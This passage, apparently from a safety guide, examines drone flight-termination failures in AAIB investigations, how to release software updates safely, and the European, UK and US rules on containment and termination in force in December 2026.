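The AAIB (2025) attributes the loss of control to software that commanded too much throttle and was too slow to correct it. The developers had tested the update in simulation, but using the flight model of an off-the-shelf drone that had less power for its weight and a slower throttle. The software also let the drone roll to 60 degrees, twice the limit on the company's larger T150.

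The main controller failed to stop the drone because the software ignored its termination commands in automatic mode. The company's other drones accepted them in every mode. The pilot had received about five minutes of termination training in a simulator and did not know about this difference. The crew had successfully tested the termination system in the hangar before the flight. The AAIB does not report which mode they used, but a test of the main controller in automatic mode should have exposed the problem.

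The company required a form for each modification so that colleagues could assess its risks. The developers did not complete one for the update because they believed the form for the original automatic mode covered it. There was no formal review before the test, and nobody was responsible for overseeing test flights.

Extra processing hardware on the drone had also interfered with satellite reception, so the crew could not set a geofence. The pilot wanted to abort at first, but then learned that a colleague had flown without a geofence and that the rules for this category of flight did not require one. He continued because he had several ways to terminate the flight, although one of them did not work in the mode he was about to test.

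In CHIRP's *Software Coding?*, an advisory board at a British safety reporting programme says it would first have switched off automatic mode, which might have restored control and would at least have let the main controller terminate the flight. The board also says the approved area was not more than 150 metres from buildings, whereas the AAIB describes it as at least 150 metres away. This matters because the rules for the flight required that distance from certain built-up areas.

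The company took 13 safety actions. The main controller can now terminate the flight in automatic mode, and changes to simulators go through the same review as changes to aircraft. Tests of automatic mode start with pitch and roll limited to 30 degrees, and the company will raise this limit in steps.

### Releasing an update

An update can invalidate evidence about parts that nobody meant to change, so it is safest to treat the updated drone as a new system. An engineer can begin with an impact analysis, which lists every change to code, settings and hardware, and everything that depends on those changes. For the T005, the new throttle control required a simulation of that specific aircraft, the extra processor required a reception test, and the changed automatic mode required a test of every stop command in that mode.

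The team should use the analysis to decide which tests to repeat. After a change to the code that handles commands, modes or motors, it should repeat the tests in every mode and with the autopilot hung. After a change of antenna or computer, it should repeat the range and jamming tests. The team must also test protections that the update was not supposed to affect, since a filter of only 200 milliseconds disabled a protection on the Orca. A CAA safety notice that CHIRP cites recommends a test flight after any update or modification.

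Testing one change at a time makes an unexpected warning easier to trace. AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) describes a flight to test a drone's response to breaching its geofence, which was also the first flight with a new transponder. Two radio failsafe errors appeared and cleared by themselves, and the flight continued.

Suppose an update makes one flight in 100 fail. If an operator installed it at once on 100 drones that each flew eight times a day, about eight flights would fail on the first day. A staged release, which should stop after any unexplained failure, might start with one drone making ten flights over empty ground. These flights would catch gross errors but would have a 90% chance of missing this fault. Ten drones could then make 30 flights each over low-risk areas. The chance that all 300 flights succeed is 5%, so the operator would probably find the fault before it reached the other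 90 drones.

The operator also needs to be able to return to the old software. This requires keeping the old version together with its settings and practising the return on one drone, because the old version may not accept settings that the new one has changed. Returning also restores the faults that the update removed, so the signer has to compare that risk with the risk of keeping the update.

Operators can make that comparison only if they know which updates exist. *SA 44* (2025), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), gives advice issued after the loss of the Matternet M2 near Zurich. That drone's software could use only two of its three motion units. ArduPilot's software could use all three from version 3.6.12, but only if the owner also set a particular parameter to 7, which is 111 in binary, with one digit for each unit.

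The flight controller's manufacturer published this as a service bulletin on a discussion forum. It later stated there that all users should have at least version 4, but gave no date, so an operator cannot tell whether the instruction came before or after the last inspection. Under the Swiss advice, manufacturers should list, identify and date their bulletins, make the timing of revisions clear and inform operators promptly.

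Developers may also use AI to write an update. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which AI models and versions they used.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The rules for keeping a drone inside its area, known as containment, and for ending its flight differ in who must follow them and how much proof they require.

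| Rule | Who is bound | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| SORA 2.5 with EASA's means of compliance | Operators in Europe whose flights need individual authorisation | The drone will stay out of neighbouring areas, with stronger evidence where more people are at risk |
| UK SORA | Operators who need a comparable authorisation from the CAA | Much the same, in an application to the CAA |
| Part 108 | Nobody yet; if adopted, US operators who fly beyond the pilot's sight, and manufacturers of their drones | A safe drone, an approved flying area, trained staff and records |
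| RCC 319 | Users of US test ranges that apply the standard and require a termination system | A termination system that is highly reliable and independent of the vehicle's other systems |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | US military organisations that develop or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Realistic testing, limits on each attack and a way to deactivate the system |

SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, comes from an international group of aviation authorities. The operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result determines which of six assurance levels applies. The operator also assesses what would happen if the drone left its flying area. Under version 2.5, this second assessment determines whether containment must have low, medium or high robustness.

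*Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (sUAS News, 2021) gives EASA's three requirements for the stricter cases. The probability of the drone leaving the operational volume must be acceptable for the risk. No single failure may take the drone outside the ground buffer. If a development error in software or electronics could directly cause the drone to leave that buffer, the manufacturer must have developed the software or electronics to a standard or method that EASA accepts.

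In May 2022, EASA published a way to meet these requirements with a flight termination system. CAA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) reproduces the text, which also covers two standard types of operation. For these, the pilot's means of termination and the way the pilot activates it must both be "reliable, predictable and independent" of the automatic flight control. The means of termination must also force the drone down and prevent powered sideways movement. The T005's main controller would not have qualified, because the automatic mode could block the command.

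According to Unmanned Airspace, operators at the second-lowest assurance level may simply declare that they meet this standard if the drone measures at most three metres and has at most 34 kilojoules of kinetic energy. sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for "enhanced containment" provisions* (2022) says that applicants using a different approach need a design verification report from EASA. EASA wrote its 2022 document for an earlier version of SORA, so applicants should confirm which of the new robustness levels it satisfies. For the two highest assurance levels, EASA's *Final MOC Light-UAS.2510-01 SAIL V and VI* (2025) sets out how to show that the drone's systems are safe.

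In EASA's published responses to comments on the draft, one commenter treats a compliant termination system as failing less than once in 100 flight hours. At one failure in 100 hours, a complete test before every one-hour flight would give an average failure probability of 0.5%. If crews tested only every 100 hours, the average would be about 37%, using the exact formula 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) because λT would be too large for the simple one.

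National rules can differ. FOCA's *UAS AltMoC–001 SORA Containment Risk Assessment* gives Switzerland's method for deciding when the stricter containment applies. EASA has not evaluated this method. CEN's *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (2026), a European standard with test methods and pass criteria, went to a formal vote in April.

Britain adopted its version of SORA on 23 April 2025. The CAA's *AAIB investigation to Malloy Aeronautics T150 (UAS registration n/a)* links the change to a recommendation that every safety feature in a safety case be adequately defined and have operating procedures. The CAA had already changed its audits after the Goodwood accident. According to the AAIB, as quoted in Urban Air Mobility News, teams now review each other's work and judge the quality of a safety case instead of ticking boxes.

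The AAIB addressed 13 of its Goodwood recommendations to the CAA. CAA's *RPAS* lists the responses to nine as adequate, three as partially adequate and one as not adequate. The CAA added guidance on current maps, reaction times and radio interference. One response was listed as not adequate because the CAA did not require operators to submit radio surveys. The CAA also recommends flight recorders but does not require them.

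In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025 and reopened it for comments in January 2026. The proposal would require operators to follow the manufacturer's instructions and complete preflight checks, according to Knobbe Martens. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives 2 April 2026 as the original deadline for a final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under White House review on 3 December, four days before a statutory deadline. Until a final rule takes effect, complying with the draft does not give an operator permission to fly.

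RCC 319 is the flight termination standard of the Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges. It sets a reliability goal of 0.999 at 95% confidence, and each range can adapt the details. Demonstrating 0.999 reliability at that confidence by testing alone would take 2,995 stops without a failure, so programmes also rely on redundancy, component tests and analysis.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, does not apply to unarmed drones, however autonomous. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits to end the attack or request further operator input. The weapon's display must give clear feedback on its status and show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system.

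Unless an exception applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. An update requires a new review only if it changes the weapon so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days to the directive that sets these rules, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

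### How much proof a small drone needs

After the Goodwood accident, the AAIB recommended standards for the design, production, maintenance and reliability of every drone that can strike with more than 80 joules of energy. A T005 reaches that energy after falling 1.8 metres, so the recommendation covers many small drones. People under a flight path cannot inspect the aircraft, and the operator's statements to the authority may be false.

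The Airspeeder was three metres long, and its kinetic energy at its stated top speed was about 23 kilojoules. Both figures would have been within EASA's limits for a declaration, though flying beside an audience might have required a higher assurance level.

The CAA mainly objects that authorised drone operations vary too widely for one set of requirements. It considers demanding a full safety management system from every operator neither practicable nor proportionate. It inspects large, custom-built drones and observes a test flight, but finds this impractical for many other drones and concentrates its inspectors on the highest risks. EASA likewise defends declarations as a way to keep the rules proportionate and simple.

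Requiring strict proof can also do harm. A company that builds ten drones a year cannot easily run 3,000 stop tests after each change, so it may delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault. It may also choose a category of flight with fewer requirements. The T005 flew in such a category, which exempted it from the company's own safety case.

Many useful checks take little time or money, although both sides have good reasons in the dispute over expensive reliability figures. At White Waltham, somebody could have selected automatic mode on the ground and pressed the termination button in about a minute. Checks like this are proportionate for any drone. Large test campaigns are easier to justify when the stop function is the main thing that keeps a heavy drone away from people, as it was at Goodwood.

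### What operators have to do

Operators should make sure that everyone with a stop control can see the current mode and knows whether the control works in it. If a control does not work in some modes, a label or a line in a manual is a poor substitute for changing the software.

The crew must also agree who may stop the flight. At White Waltham, a second operator had a working termination control and heard the pilot shout, but did not use it before the pilot did. The AAIB thought this operator was probably not mentally prepared to act. Goodwood's written procedure also delayed the stop. After losing the signal, the pilot was to repeat "dark" over the radio while spotters checked for people, then try to reconnect, and only then call "kill". The buffer allowed 2.1 seconds for all this. Anyone with a stop control should be allowed to use it without permission once the drone crosses an agreed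 line.

Crews also need to rehearse fixed phrases along with the actions. In June 2023, a Malloy T150 flying in manual mode breached its geofence and switched to an automatic mode. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual, and the drone crashed because the throttle was too low. According to the AAIB, the operator has since stopped using manual mode and encouraged crews to use standard phrases. Rehearsals should use a simulator with the aircraft's real software and settings, and include a scenario in which the stop command fails.

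For each flight, the operator should record the software version and settings, and the time of each mode change, warning and stop command. Crews should report near misses and failed tests as well as accidents. Airspeeder had a hard landing on 3 July 2019 after a battery cable connection failed. The company did not report it, as the rules required, and the CAA's inspectors learned of the landing only when they arrived to watch the next day's flight.
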